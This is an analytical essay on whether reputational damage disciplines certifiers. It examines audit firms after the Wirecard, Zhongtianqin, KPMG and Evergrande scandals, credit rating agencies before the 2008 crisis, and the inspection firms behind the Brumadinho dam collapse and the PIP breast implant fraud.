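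Two well-known German clients that left EY, the asset manager DWS and the state-owned development bank KfW, are not among the eight. Like Commerzbank, both are financial institutions, which depend heavily on trust and have their own regulators.

The audit regulator penalized EY later, in 2023, with a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies and banks. The fine was about half of what an average partner at a British Big Four firm earned in 2022. The ban cost EY more, but it also ended the natural experiment, because EY could not win such clients during the ban however much companies trusted it.

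The departures in 2021 and 2022 are therefore the better measure of reputation, but an imperfect one, because legal proceedings over the audits were still under way and a company choosing an auditor in 2022 could have foreseen that regulators might restrict EY. Seven of the eight companies moved to another Big Four firm, which fits Coffee's view that these firms mostly exchange clients after each other's scandals.

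### Partners in China who had done nothing wrong

Zhongtianqin was China's largest audit firm until 2001, when one of its clients, Yinguangxia, turned out to have invented much of its profit. The authorities banned two partners from auditing listed companies, and the firm collapsed. At the time, no investor had won a civil lawsuit against the auditor of a listed Chinese company. *Reputational Implications for Partners After a Major Audit Failure* studies what happened to the other partners, whom nobody had accused.

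These partners lost market share after 2001 and were less likely than partners from other large firms to work for a reputable auditor. They also charged less, and investors reacted less to the profits their clients reported. *Reputational Implications for Partners After a Major Audit Failure* concludes that the scandal damaged the reputations of people who had no part in it.

Some of this could have happened to any partner whose firm closed. Partners who have to find a new job will probably lose clients, and those in the comparison group had not lost their firm. But the study also compares partners within Zhongtianqin, and those from the branch that had audited Yinguangxia did worse than the rest. Both groups had lost their firm, so the difference between them is more likely to reflect reputation.

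This result bears on the earlier argument that naming individual partners gives them less reason to check each other's work. Chinese audit reports already named the partners who signed them, yet a colleague's failure still harmed the innocent partners. Partners who expect this have good reason to watch their colleagues' work.

The study found no clear sign that the penalty faded between 2002 and 2009. When it extended the period to 2013, investors seemed to have become less wary of the partners' clients, but the results for fees were mixed, and new regulations in 2010 had changed the market. This punishment was severe compared with the three months in which clients left ChuoAoyama, and it fell on individuals, who could not escape it under a new company name.

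Regulators played a much larger part in a later scandal at PwC's mainland Chinese firm, which had audited the property developer Evergrande for more than a decade. China's securities regulator found that Evergrande's main subsidiary had overstated its revenue by 564 billion yuan (about $78 billion) in 2019 and 2020. In September 2024 the authorities suspended the PwC firm for six months and fined it 441 million yuan.

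Many clients, including Bank of China, had dropped PwC in the months before the suspension. Under rules issued in 2023, state-owned and listed companies had to be extremely cautious about hiring an auditor that regulators had punished in the previous three years, and by the summer of 2024 a heavy penalty was widely expected. A client could therefore have left to avoid trouble with the government even if it thought PwC's audits were excellent. Unlike in the Wirecard case, the order of events doesn't show whether clients left for that reason or because they had lost trust in the auditor's work.

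### What happens to fees?

Counting lost clients can miss much of the damage from a scandal, because an auditor may keep clients by charging less. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $20 million on annual fees of $100 million. If a quarter of its clients leave and its costs fall in proportion, it loses $5 million of profit. If every client stays but negotiates a 5% discount, it also loses $5 million, but a count of departures would show no loss.

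The reputation theory predicts that fees will fall after a scandal, since clients have no reason to pay a premium for an auditor that investors no longer trust. The former Zhongtianqin partners' lower fees fit this prediction, as does Chi and colleagues' finding that a partner's other clients push for lower fees after a restatement.

KPMG's experience in the United States was different. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, found fault with 54% of the KPMG audits it examined in 2014. From 2015 to 2017, people at KPMG secretly learned which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which allowed the audit teams to alter their working papers beforehand. After an employee reported the leak, KPMG announced in April 2017 that six people were leaving, including the head of its American audit practice. Prosecutors brought criminal charges in January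 2018.

The people responsible for the quality of KPMG's audits had cheated on the inspections meant to check it. The scandal involved no false accounts at any client, so it is a good test of whether clients care about an auditor's honesty when nobody has lost money.

*Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* (McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, 2020) compared KPMG's clients with those of the other Big Four firms in the two years before 2017 and the two years after. KPMG's clients in general were no more likely to leave after the scandal, and their audit fees did not change. Their share prices did not react distinctly when KPMG announced the dismissals, but in the days around the criminal charges they did worse than those of its rivals' clients by a small but statistically significant margin.

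McKenna and colleagues did find that clients whose inspections had leaked were more likely to leave KPMG in 2018 and 2019. The researchers used documents from the criminal trial to identify about 64 such clients a year, or 9% of KPMG's total. These clients also paid KPMG less for services other than auditing, perhaps because KPMG offered them discounts to keep them or because their directors wanted less to do with the firm.

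Audit fees may have stayed stable because clients had never paid a premium for KPMG's honesty, because the premium survived the scandal, or because it was too small to detect. In Shapiro's model, an audit that costs $100,000 to produce sells for $104,000. Losing that premium would lower the fee by about 4%, which would be easy to miss among the other year-to-year changes in a company's audit fee.

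McKenna and colleagues also found that the accounts of some of KPMG's banking clients became less reliable after the scandal, judging by the banks' provisions for bad loans. KPMG had been giving these audits extra attention because of earlier criticism from the PCAOB. One explanation they offer is that KPMG became more anxious to keep its clients, and so less willing to challenge them. If that is right, the damage to KPMG's reputation made it more lenient when, according to the theory, it should have been working to restore its name.

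### How far does the damage spread?

DeAngelo's case for large auditors depends on a scandal at one client putting the auditor's income from all the others at risk. The KPMG study suggests that the damage may be much more localized. So does older research cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, which found that clients generally did not drop their auditors after audit failures in Britain between 1987 and 1994. McKenna and colleagues cite evidence that auditors with damaged reputations lose clients and find new ones harder to win. But that evidence includes Swanquist and Whited's 2015 study of restatements concentrated in particular audit offices, so a bad office may lose business while the rest of the firm is unaffected.

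In the earlier example, an auditor with 500 clients risked nearly $100 million a year by bending the rules to keep one client worth $200,000. Refusing made financial sense if the chance of exposure was more than about 0.2%. If only the tenth of its clients closest to the scandal would leave, the auditor risks about $10 million a year, and refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is more than 2%.

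The damage from a scandal can also spread to rival firms, so that the guilty firm is harmed less than it appears to be. *Tax advisory firms and reputational costs* finds that after a tax scandal involving PwC, PwC's clients were no more likely than other companies to stop buying tax services from their auditor, but clients of the Big Four as a whole became more likely to stop. Numata and Takeda's finding that shares in rival auditors' clients fell after the Kanebo scandal also suggests that the damage spreads.

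When a scandal lowers the standing of every large auditor, clients of the auditor at fault have less reason to switch to another. The careful firms then share the damage from a failure they could not have prevented, and the lax firm keeps some of the business it should lose according to the theory.

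## Why did reputation fail to discipline ratings of structured finance?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the three large credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from risky American home loans. The agencies had long argued that their reputations were too valuable to risk on a lax rating. All three were badly wrong about the same kind of security at the same time, so an investor who stopped trusting one had few agencies with better reputations to turn to.

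Rating agencies, like auditors, are paid by the parties they assess, but they used to sell books of ratings to investors. Jeon and Lovo explain that in the early 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share the books without paying. The agencies rated corporate bonds under this arrangement for decades, and by 2007 less than 1% of corporate issues had the top grade, AAA. So the client-pays model alone can't explain why the agencies rated securities built from home loans so generously.

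### How risky loans become a AAA security

To make a structured security, a lender sells a pool of loans to a company set up for the purpose. That company raises the money by selling investors claims on the borrowers' repayments, divided into slices called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the mezzanine tranche absorbs the next, and the senior tranche loses money only after the other two have lost everything. *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (Hunt, 2009) explains that the senior tranche pays the lowest interest. The seller therefore wants it to be as large as possible, while keeping the other two large enough to convince investors that the senior tranche is safe.

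Suppose a pool holds 100 home loans of $1 million each, and every default loses half the loan. The junior slice is $10 million, the mezzanine slice is $10 million and the senior slice is $80 million. If each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, the pool loses $2.5 million a year on average. The senior slice loses money only if more than 40 borrowers default, which is practically impossible if they default independently.

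But borrowers don't default independently when house prices fall. Suppose 4% of them default in a normal year and 54% default in a housing crash, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The average default rate is still 5%, but in a crash the pool loses about $27 million, which wipes out both lower slices and takes $7 million from the senior one. The senior slice, which looked perfectly safe, therefore has a 2% chance of a loss each year.

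This is a tail risk. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a crash, and until one happens the senior slice would perform exactly as well as a slice with no risk.

Banks then bought slices of many mortgage securities, pooled them and sliced the pool again to create a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A CDO might hold 100 mezzanine slices like the one in the example, each from a different mortgage pool. If they failed independently, about two would fail in an average year, and the top 80% of the CDO, rated AAA, would be safe. But a single crash would destroy all 100 together, making even the AAA slice worthless.

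The rating therefore depends heavily on how often the agency assumes borrowers will default together. Jeon and Lovo report that in 2007 Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising, and that the model would break down if they fell by 2%. Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide had a AAA rating. When house prices did fall, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices.

The business had been very profitable. The three agencies' combined rating revenue about tripled from 1998 to 2005, growing 17% a year to reach $4.9 billion. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's revenue from structured products rose from $199 million in 2000, a third of its total revenue, to $887 million in 2006, or 44%. By the first quarter of 2007 the share was reportedly 53%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

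### Why a trusted agency may be the most lax

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a mathematical model to test the agencies' claim that their reputations kept them careful. One type of agency in the model always tells the truth, and the other does so only when that is profitable. Investors can't tell which type they are dealing with, but they revise their opinion as products with good ratings default or survive, and a default can expose an agency that has been lying.

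Mathis and colleagues found that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, an opportunistic agency always has some chance of being too lax. When its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings.

A simplified example shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose an agency makes $60 million a year from rating ordinary bonds and $40 million from rating sound complex products. It could make another $40 million a year by also giving good ratings to unsound ones. Each year there is a 5% chance of a housing crash, which would expose the inflated ratings and end the agency's whole business. At an interest rate of 10%, the future profits from honest ratings are worth $1 billion. A year of inflated ratings would therefore bring in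 an extra $40 million at an expected cost of $50 million, so the agency stays careful.

Now suppose the market for complex products grows. The agency makes $100 million a year from the sound ones and could make another $100 million from the unsound ones. Its reputation is now worth more, at $1.6 billion, but the expected cost of laxity has risen only to $80 million while the gain has risen to $100 million, so the agency becomes lax.

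If C is the yearly profit from sound complex products, M the profit from everything else, p the yearly chance of a crash and r the interest rate, the agency in this example stays careful as long as

C/(C + M) ≤ p/r.

With a 5% chance of a crash, complex products can make up as much as half of the agency's honest profits before it becomes lax. With a 2% chance, the limit is a fifth. The number of unsound products doesn't affect the limit, because they all fail in the same crash, like the 100 audits that relied on one flawed method in the earlier example.

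The example holds fees constant, but an agency can charge more for a rating when investors trust it. Suppose an agency that investors half trust can make only $20 million this year by being lax, but could make $100 million a year once they trust it fully. It has good reason to be honest and wait for the higher fees. A fully trusted agency can make the $100 million immediately and has no higher fees to wait for, so it has more reason to be lax.

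This seems to contradict Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of bad news, in which trusted firms have the strongest reason to invest in quality. But in their model a firm saves the same amount by skimping on quality, whatever its reputation, whereas a rating agency's clients pay for its reputation, so a better reputation makes a false rating more valuable.

As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the AAA-rated share of securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit records) rose over the eight years before they wrote, other things being equal. The trend fits their model, but it would also appear if the agencies had sincerely become more optimistic as house prices rose, so it doesn't show that they knew the ratings were too high.

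### No reputation to lose

Hunt sees a more basic problem than the agencies' mix of income. He argues that an agency can't have a valuable reputation for rating something it has never rated, so it has nothing to lose by rating a new product badly. Mortgage securities date from the 1980s, but subprime ones became important only in the 2000s, and CDOs built from them were newer still.

An agency that knows it can't rate a new product well could decline to rate it. But it would give up fees now, and Hunt doesn't think agencies expect to profit more by waiting. Investors may be acting sensibly when they rely on the rating. If agencies rate most new products well, investors can reasonably trust ratings of new products in general, even knowing that some are bad.

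One objection is that a bad rating of a CDO could also damage the agency's reputation for rating corporate bonds. Agencies use the same letter grades for both and describe them as consistent, which is presumably why investors trusted AAA ratings on a product with no history. If investors trusted CDO ratings because they trusted bond ratings, bad CDO ratings should also be able to make them doubt bond ratings.

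Hunt answers that the spillover is weak in practice and that a large enough new market would outweigh it anyway. Mathis and colleagues also make the second point. If the spillover is weak, however, reputation restrains agencies less than it does in their model. The agency in the earlier example stayed careful partly because a scandal would also cost it the $60 million a year it made from ordinary bonds. Without that loss, a scandal would cost it only its reputation in complex products, worth $400 million. The expected cost of laxity would then be $20 million, half of the $40 million it would gain.

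Hunt's argument depends on the agency knowing that it can't rate the product well. An agency that trusts a bad model will rate the product even if it has a great deal to lose. He proposes making agencies give up their profits from new-product ratings that turn out to be bad, unless they disclosed the low quality at the time. This would reduce the reward for laxity instead of relying on damage to a reputation that doesn't exist yet. However, the profits could be recovered only after the losses appeared, which could take many years.

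### Why ratings get worse in a boom

Agencies' incentive to inflate ratings also changes with the economy. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a market in which some investors take ratings at face value and others check them. They show that agencies in this model are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting or when an agency expects little damage to its reputation, and they argue that both conditions are typical of booms.

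Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2013) reach a similar conclusion in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*. In a boom, fees are high, defaults are rare, and agencies must compete harder for skilled analysts. Accurate ratings therefore cost more to produce when mistakes are least likely to be discovered. The Congressional Research Service also lists inadequate staffing, despite the agencies' high profits, among the possible causes of inflated ratings.

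The effect is stronger if the agency expects the boom to end. Suppose it makes $300 million a year now and expects to make $100 million a year afterward. At an interest rate of 10%, if the boom is about to end, its future profits are worth about $1 billion, or a little over three years of its present profit. If it expected to make $300 million a year forever, they would be worth ten years of its present profit. Klein and Leffler's seller stayed honest because the gain from a year of cheating was small compared with its future profits, but at the top of a boom that gain is at its largest relative to future profits.

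Both papers present models, and both appeared after the crisis they help to explain. But they offer a reason why ratings of an established product could also get worse, which Hunt's argument leaves out.

### Did the agencies sell permission instead of information?

Before the crisis, Frank Partnoy had offered a different explanation in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He started from the paradox that the rating agencies had become richer and more important since the mid-1970s even though their ratings had become less informative to investors. The agencies had failed to foresee several large defaults, and in October 1998, when the credit quality of most bonds fell sharply, they left most ratings unchanged. Ratings matched later defaults fairly well, but Partnoy thought this was largely because the agencies corrected them after bad news came out.

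Partnoy argued that regulators' use of ratings had turned the agencies into sellers of regulatory licences, a far more lucrative business than informing investors. He proposed that regulators stop using ratings and instead use credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond.

The licence explains why agencies could keep customers after losing credibility, and why investors might not object to an inflated rating. A bank can hold less capital against a AAA security, so it benefits from the grade even if it suspects the grade is too high, particularly if the security pays more interest than a truly safe one. Such a bank has little reason to penalise the agency for inflating the rating.

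The licence made AAA ratings valuable, but it doesn't by itself explain why structured products did so much worse than corporate bonds, because regulators had used ratings of both for decades. The likely reason is that banks can design structured securities to qualify for AAA and produce them in bulk, while a manufacturer can't easily redesign itself to earn a higher rating. Jeon and Lovo describe investment banks building securities to exploit the rules, with active help from the agencies.

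In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) defend reputation. They build a model in which concern for reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. They blame distorted ratings on regulators' reliance on them, and consider the debate over who pays a distraction.

They are right that changing who pays wouldn't be enough, since an investor who wants the licence may also prefer a generous rating. But reputation can keep ratings accurate only if investors find out about bad ones. In the housing example there was an 82% chance that nobody would find out for a decade, and abolishing the licence wouldn't make crashes more frequent. Their defence is more convincing for corporate bonds, which default one at a time and in most years, than for securities that fail all at once.

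In 2010 Congress ordered regulators to stop relying on ratings. If the ratings business had depended on its regulatory licence, it should have shrunk afterward. Jeon and Lovo put Moody's ratings revenue at $1.779 billion in 2007, and Moody's reported $3.759 billion for 2024, more than twice as much before adjusting for inflation. Investors may therefore have valued ratings for other reasons all along. But this is only a partial test, because foreign regulators still use ratings and so part of the licence survived.

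### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. John Coffee told Congress in 2008 that an agency received one fee for explaining its model and indicating the likely grade, and a second for delivering the rating. A client that disliked the likely grade could decline the rating, and investors would never learn of that grade.

Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating an unsound product AAA, and the agencies' mistakes are independent. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating, the product has a 49% chance of getting AAA. The threat of losing their reputations cannot prevent this inflation, because none of the agencies has been lax.

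However, most American bonds carry two ratings. This protects investors in the example, because the chance that at least two of the three agencies make the mistake is only about 10%, lower than for a single agency. But the protection depends on the agencies making different mistakes. If all three assume that house prices won't fall, they approve the same unsound products, and a second opinion adds nothing. Shopping probably inflated many ratings at the margin, but it is a weaker explanation for why so many products with more than one AAA rating failed.

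Competition might make agencies more willing to please the client. Jeon and Lovo describe two studies of agencies facing a new rival, which found opposite results. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch became a serious competitor, Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings. Doherty and colleagues (2011) found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, which only A. M. Best had rated before, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best did.

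The two findings may be compatible. An insurer with the same grade as weaker companies could gain by passing a stricter test, so a new rating agency could win customers by being strict. A strict new agency has little to offer issuers that mainly want to reach a grade required by regulators or investment guidelines. Competition would therefore do the most harm where the regulatory licence matters most. McLennan and Park's model also gives a reason to expect harm from competition, which in the model shrinks the premium that an honest auditor would lose.

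### Could it have been an honest mistake?

The agencies could have been careful and still wrong. American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, so recent data contained almost no information about how a mortgage pool would perform if they did. An analyst could sincerely have treated the risk as negligible, just as Foster and Young's unskilled fund manager may believe he has talent.

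Griffin and Tang (2012) provide the strongest evidence against this explanation. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, they examined 916 CDOs and compared the size of the AAA slice that one leading agency approved with the size that the agency's main model supported. The agency often made adjustments outside the model that enlarged the slice, and these tended to be largest for the CDOs whose AAA slices would otherwise have been smallest.

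The agency later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others, which suggests that analysts hadn't been correcting for strengths that the model missed. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. Even if the model was bad because of a mistaken assumption about house prices, that wouldn't explain why the agency approved larger slices than the model allowed.

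Later legal settlements also describe commercial pressure. When S&P settled with the US Justice Department in 2015, it acknowledged that its relationships with issuers had influenced decisions about updating its CDO model. In its 2017 settlement, Moody's acknowledged that it had judged some structured products by a more lenient standard than the one it published. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and both had reason to agree on wording that would end an expensive dispute. Even so, these statements are hard to reconcile with the view that the agencies were simply unlucky.

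Model error probably caused most of the damage, in that a correct model of a housing crash would have prevented many of the ratings. But incentives may have affected the size of the error. An agency loses business if it replaces an optimistic model with a cautious one before its rivals do, so it has less reason to look for flaws in the optimistic one. It can be lax without lying about individual securities if it saves effort by not checking an assumption that brings in money.

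### What the crisis cost the agencies

S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle with the Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Moody's penalty equaled about 15 months of profit at the 2007 level of $701 million a year. But it came roughly a decade after the ratings, and discounted at 10% a year for ten years, $864 million is worth about $333 million, less than half of one year's profit. An executive who foresaw the exact penalty in 2007 might still have thought the business worthwhile.

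These payments were legal penalties, and few investors or issuers also penalised the agencies by taking their business elsewhere. The table shows the three agencies' share of ratings by SEC-recognised agencies. The overall figures for 2007 and 2012 come from Carrier Management (2013), and those for 2023 from an SEC staff report (2025). For structured finance, the first figure is Hunt's and the second comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012).

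| Share held by Moody's, S&P and Fitch | 2007–08 | 2012 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings outstanding | 98.8% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Structured finance ratings outstanding | 96% | 91% | 67.2% |

The overall share understates how far the three agencies have fallen in structured finance, where they had failed, because government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings and they issue nearly 99% of those. But the 67.2% figure for structured finance is too low, because DBRS, a smaller agency, had recently moved many of its existing ratings into that category from the government one. Without DBRS's structured finance ratings, the three agencies' share would be about 87%, so their true loss since 2008 is between nine and 29 percentage points.

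New deals show the agencies' current market shares more clearly than old ratings do. In 2023 Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the smaller firms, rated 63% by value of new American commercial mortgage securities without government backing, compared with 50% for Moody's and 38% for S&P. The shares add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings. Evidently a newcomer could win customers from the better-known agencies, at least in this part of the market.

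The three agencies still had 86% of corporate ratings at the end of 2023, and they took 91.9% of the industry's revenue that year, compared with 94.7% in 2012. These figures fit well with Hunt's view that failure in a new product does little harm to the rest of an agency's business. Mathis and colleagues' model depends on the opposite, because other income keeps an agency careful only if the agency would lose that income after such a failure.

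Lost market share is also an imperfect measure of lost trust, because issuers may have moved to smaller agencies for lower fees or more generous ratings. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had warned that ratings on private loans might be inflated. The *ESMA public response annex*, part of a submission to the European Union's markets regulator, includes the article and later coverage of the newer agencies that rate such loans.

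A rating agency also still needs a regulator's permission to enter the market. Egan-Jones (2026), a small agency that says investors pay for most of its ratings, announced in August 2026 that the SEC had declined to register it for structured finance and government bonds, both of which it had been registered for before. The SEC may have had good reasons, but investors who distrust the large agencies can punish them only by switching to a rival that regulators allow to compete.

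## What happened to the certifiers after the Brumadinho dam collapse and the PIP implant scandal?

Like a credit rating, a dam's stability certificate or a medical device's safety approval is partly a legal permit. The client pays for it and can't operate without it, whether or not anyone trusts the firm that signs it. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection group TÜV SÜD declared a mining dam near Brumadinho stable four months before it collapsed in January 2019, killing 272 people. Another German inspection group, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

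The two groups are separate companies, but both grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and the initials they share stand for "technical inspection association" in German. Neither is listed on a stock exchange, so researchers can't use the groups' own share prices to measure what the scandals cost them.

### What TÜV SÜD's engineers signed

The Brumadinho dam held back tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore, at a mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Owners of such dams must send Brazil's mining agency a declaration of stability twice a year, issued by a specialist auditor. Operations must stop without one, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), so Vale had a strong reason to want the auditor to declare the dam stable.

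A dam's safety factor is the strength of its material divided by the load acting on it. If it drops below 1, the dam should fail. In its 2018 audit, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which trapped water can't escape fast enough and the tailings may suddenly flow like a liquid. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), the auditors treated anything above 1.05 as stable, although Canadian guidelines recommend 1.5.

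A factor of 1.09 leaves little room for error. If the tailings were about 8% weaker than the auditors estimated, the true factor would be 1. With a calculated factor of 1.5, they would have to be a third weaker for that to happen.

World Mine Tailings Failures also criticises the data behind the estimate. The calculation used unreliable measurements of water pressure inside the dam, and the instruments that tracked its internal movement had not been installed correctly. The auditors did not know what might set off liquefaction, but they found that if it happened, the entire dam would fail at once.

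TÜV SÜD told Vale about some of the problems. Its report included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a new system for detecting tiny movements in the soil, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. But the report also concluded that the dam met the minimum legal requirements, so Vale could keep operating.

The dam gave way at 12:28 on 25 January 2019. About 12 million cubic metres of waste poured over Vale's buildings and the communities downstream. The collapse killed 272 people, counting the unborn children of two pregnant women.

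### The pressure to sign

Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian office knew the dam was unsafe and gave in to pressure from Vale. They rely partly on internal emails from May 2018. Victims and relatives suing TÜV SÜD in Munich say that employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of Vale's structures, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026).

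If this is right, refusing to certify the dam would have cost TÜV SÜD much more than the fee for one dam. A mining company with many dams can take all its business elsewhere, as Enron could have taken its audit and consulting work away from Andersen.

Prosecutors also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. If so, Vale could have shopped for a certificate, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. An auditor that expects a rival to sign anyway has less reason to refuse, because refusing would lose the client without making anyone safer.

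Vale may have learned little from the audit. A committee that Vale set up after the collapse concluded that the company had known about safety problems at the dam since 2003 and knew a collapse could kill many people (summarised in Jasi, *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*). The workers and residents below the dam most needed an honest audit, but they had no say in who carried it out.

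The court in Munich is also trying to establish how much TÜV SÜD's German staff knew. In December 2026 a Brazilian engineer testified that a German colleague had been seen as a kind of superior, but that the two of them had not discussed technical questions, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. The claimants' lawyer argues that Brazilian staff presented their concerns to the German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam followed.

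### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. According to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the company argues that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when its engineers issued them, that the German parent company had no part in them, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. TÜV SÜD also maintains that nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse.

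In another statement, TÜV SÜD said the declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received the document. But the regulator needed to know how much could go wrong before the dam fell, not just whether it was standing at the time. A safety factor of 1.09 left very little margin.

An expert panel hired by Vale's lawyers reached findings that give the auditing company some support. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) found that the monitoring instruments had detected no significant change before the dam failed. It attributed the failure to slow deformation inside the dam, combined with a loss of strength after heavy rain. An auditor who relied on warning signs could therefore have missed the danger. But a dam that can fail without warning needs a larger safety margin, and the auditors had calculated that this one's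 was small.

Brazil's federal police concluded that a different trigger, drilling into the dam and injecting water, had caused the collapse. Engineers from Vale and TÜV SÜD then asked the Superior Court of Justice to stop the criminal cases, because the original charges had described liquefaction without a specific trigger. The court unanimously refused in June 2026, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. The judge who led the review thought that years of neglect and a final trigger could both be to blame, and left the technical dispute for trial.

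The public quickly learned that TÜV SÜD had certified the dam, but nearly eight years later there was still no judgment on how much blame the company deserved. This uncertainty weakens the threat to a certifier's reputation.

### The cases in Brazil and Germany

The table shows where the main cases against TÜV SÜD and its staff stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Who is accused or sued | Progress |
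|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases in Brazil | 16 people, Vale and TÜV SÜD | Witness hearings began in February 2026; questioning of the defendants is due to start in March 2027 |
| Civil case in Munich | TÜV SÜD's parent company | About 1,500 claimants want roughly €600 million; a decision is expected in 2027 |
| Criminal investigation in Munich | A German TÜV SÜD manager | Prosecutors have investigated since 2019 but have not brought charges |

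In Brazil, the individual defendants face charges of homicide and environmental crimes, while the two companies face only environmental charges. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Justice revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, making him a defendant again (Agência Brasil, 2026).

The Munich civil court is applying Brazilian law. It has appointed a technical expert to assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was high enough to justify the certificate, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The claimants argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, Vale would have had to restrict its operations and people would have left the area.

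The German criminal investigation may run out of time. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal campaign group that supported the original complaint, warns in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the limitation period ends in January 2029. German media reported that prosecutors first went to TÜV SÜD's headquarters in 2024 to collect evidence. The prosecutors blame the delay on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

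Even a large penalty deters less when it is delayed. If TÜV SÜD had to pay the full €600 million in 2027, about nine years after it certified the dam, the payment would have been worth about €254 million in 2018 at a discount rate of 10%. Someone who thought in 2018 that signing added a one-in-1,000 chance of such a judgment would have estimated the expected cost at about €254,000.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

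In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies approve many medical devices. National governments authorise these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. An approved device carries a CE mark followed by the notified body's four-digit number, though few patients would know which firm the number refers to.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland in the late 1990s to review its implants' design documents and its quality system, the procedures it used to control production. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, all announced in advance. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment that TÜV Rheinland had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants.

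Advance notice of inspections made PIP's fraud easier to hide. PIP had permission to use a medical silicone gel, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to conceal this from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

The fraud came to light after French surgeons reported that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. Inspectors from the French medical products regulator visited the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France.

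Implants fail one at a time, so the ruptures gave doctors a kind of evidence that a tailings dam doesn't provide. Even so, PIP had used the industrial gel for years before the regulator found it. The ruptures were also stronger evidence about PIP than about TÜV Rheinland, which might have been careful and still been deceived.

### Could the women sue the certifier?

PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead. This fits the insurance explanation of why outsiders value a large auditor.

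Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required notified bodies to do.

The European court ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also said the approval system existed to protect patients, and that national law determined when a patient could claim damages from a notified body.

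Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence. In 2020, however, the court ruled in a health insurer's case that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

French courts disagreed with each other for years:

- **2013:** A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable.
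- **2015:** An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that decision.
- **2017:** The Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to 20,000 women in another case, or €3,000 each.
- **2018:** France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 ruling.
- **2021:** The Paris Court of Appeal, rehearing the first case, found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

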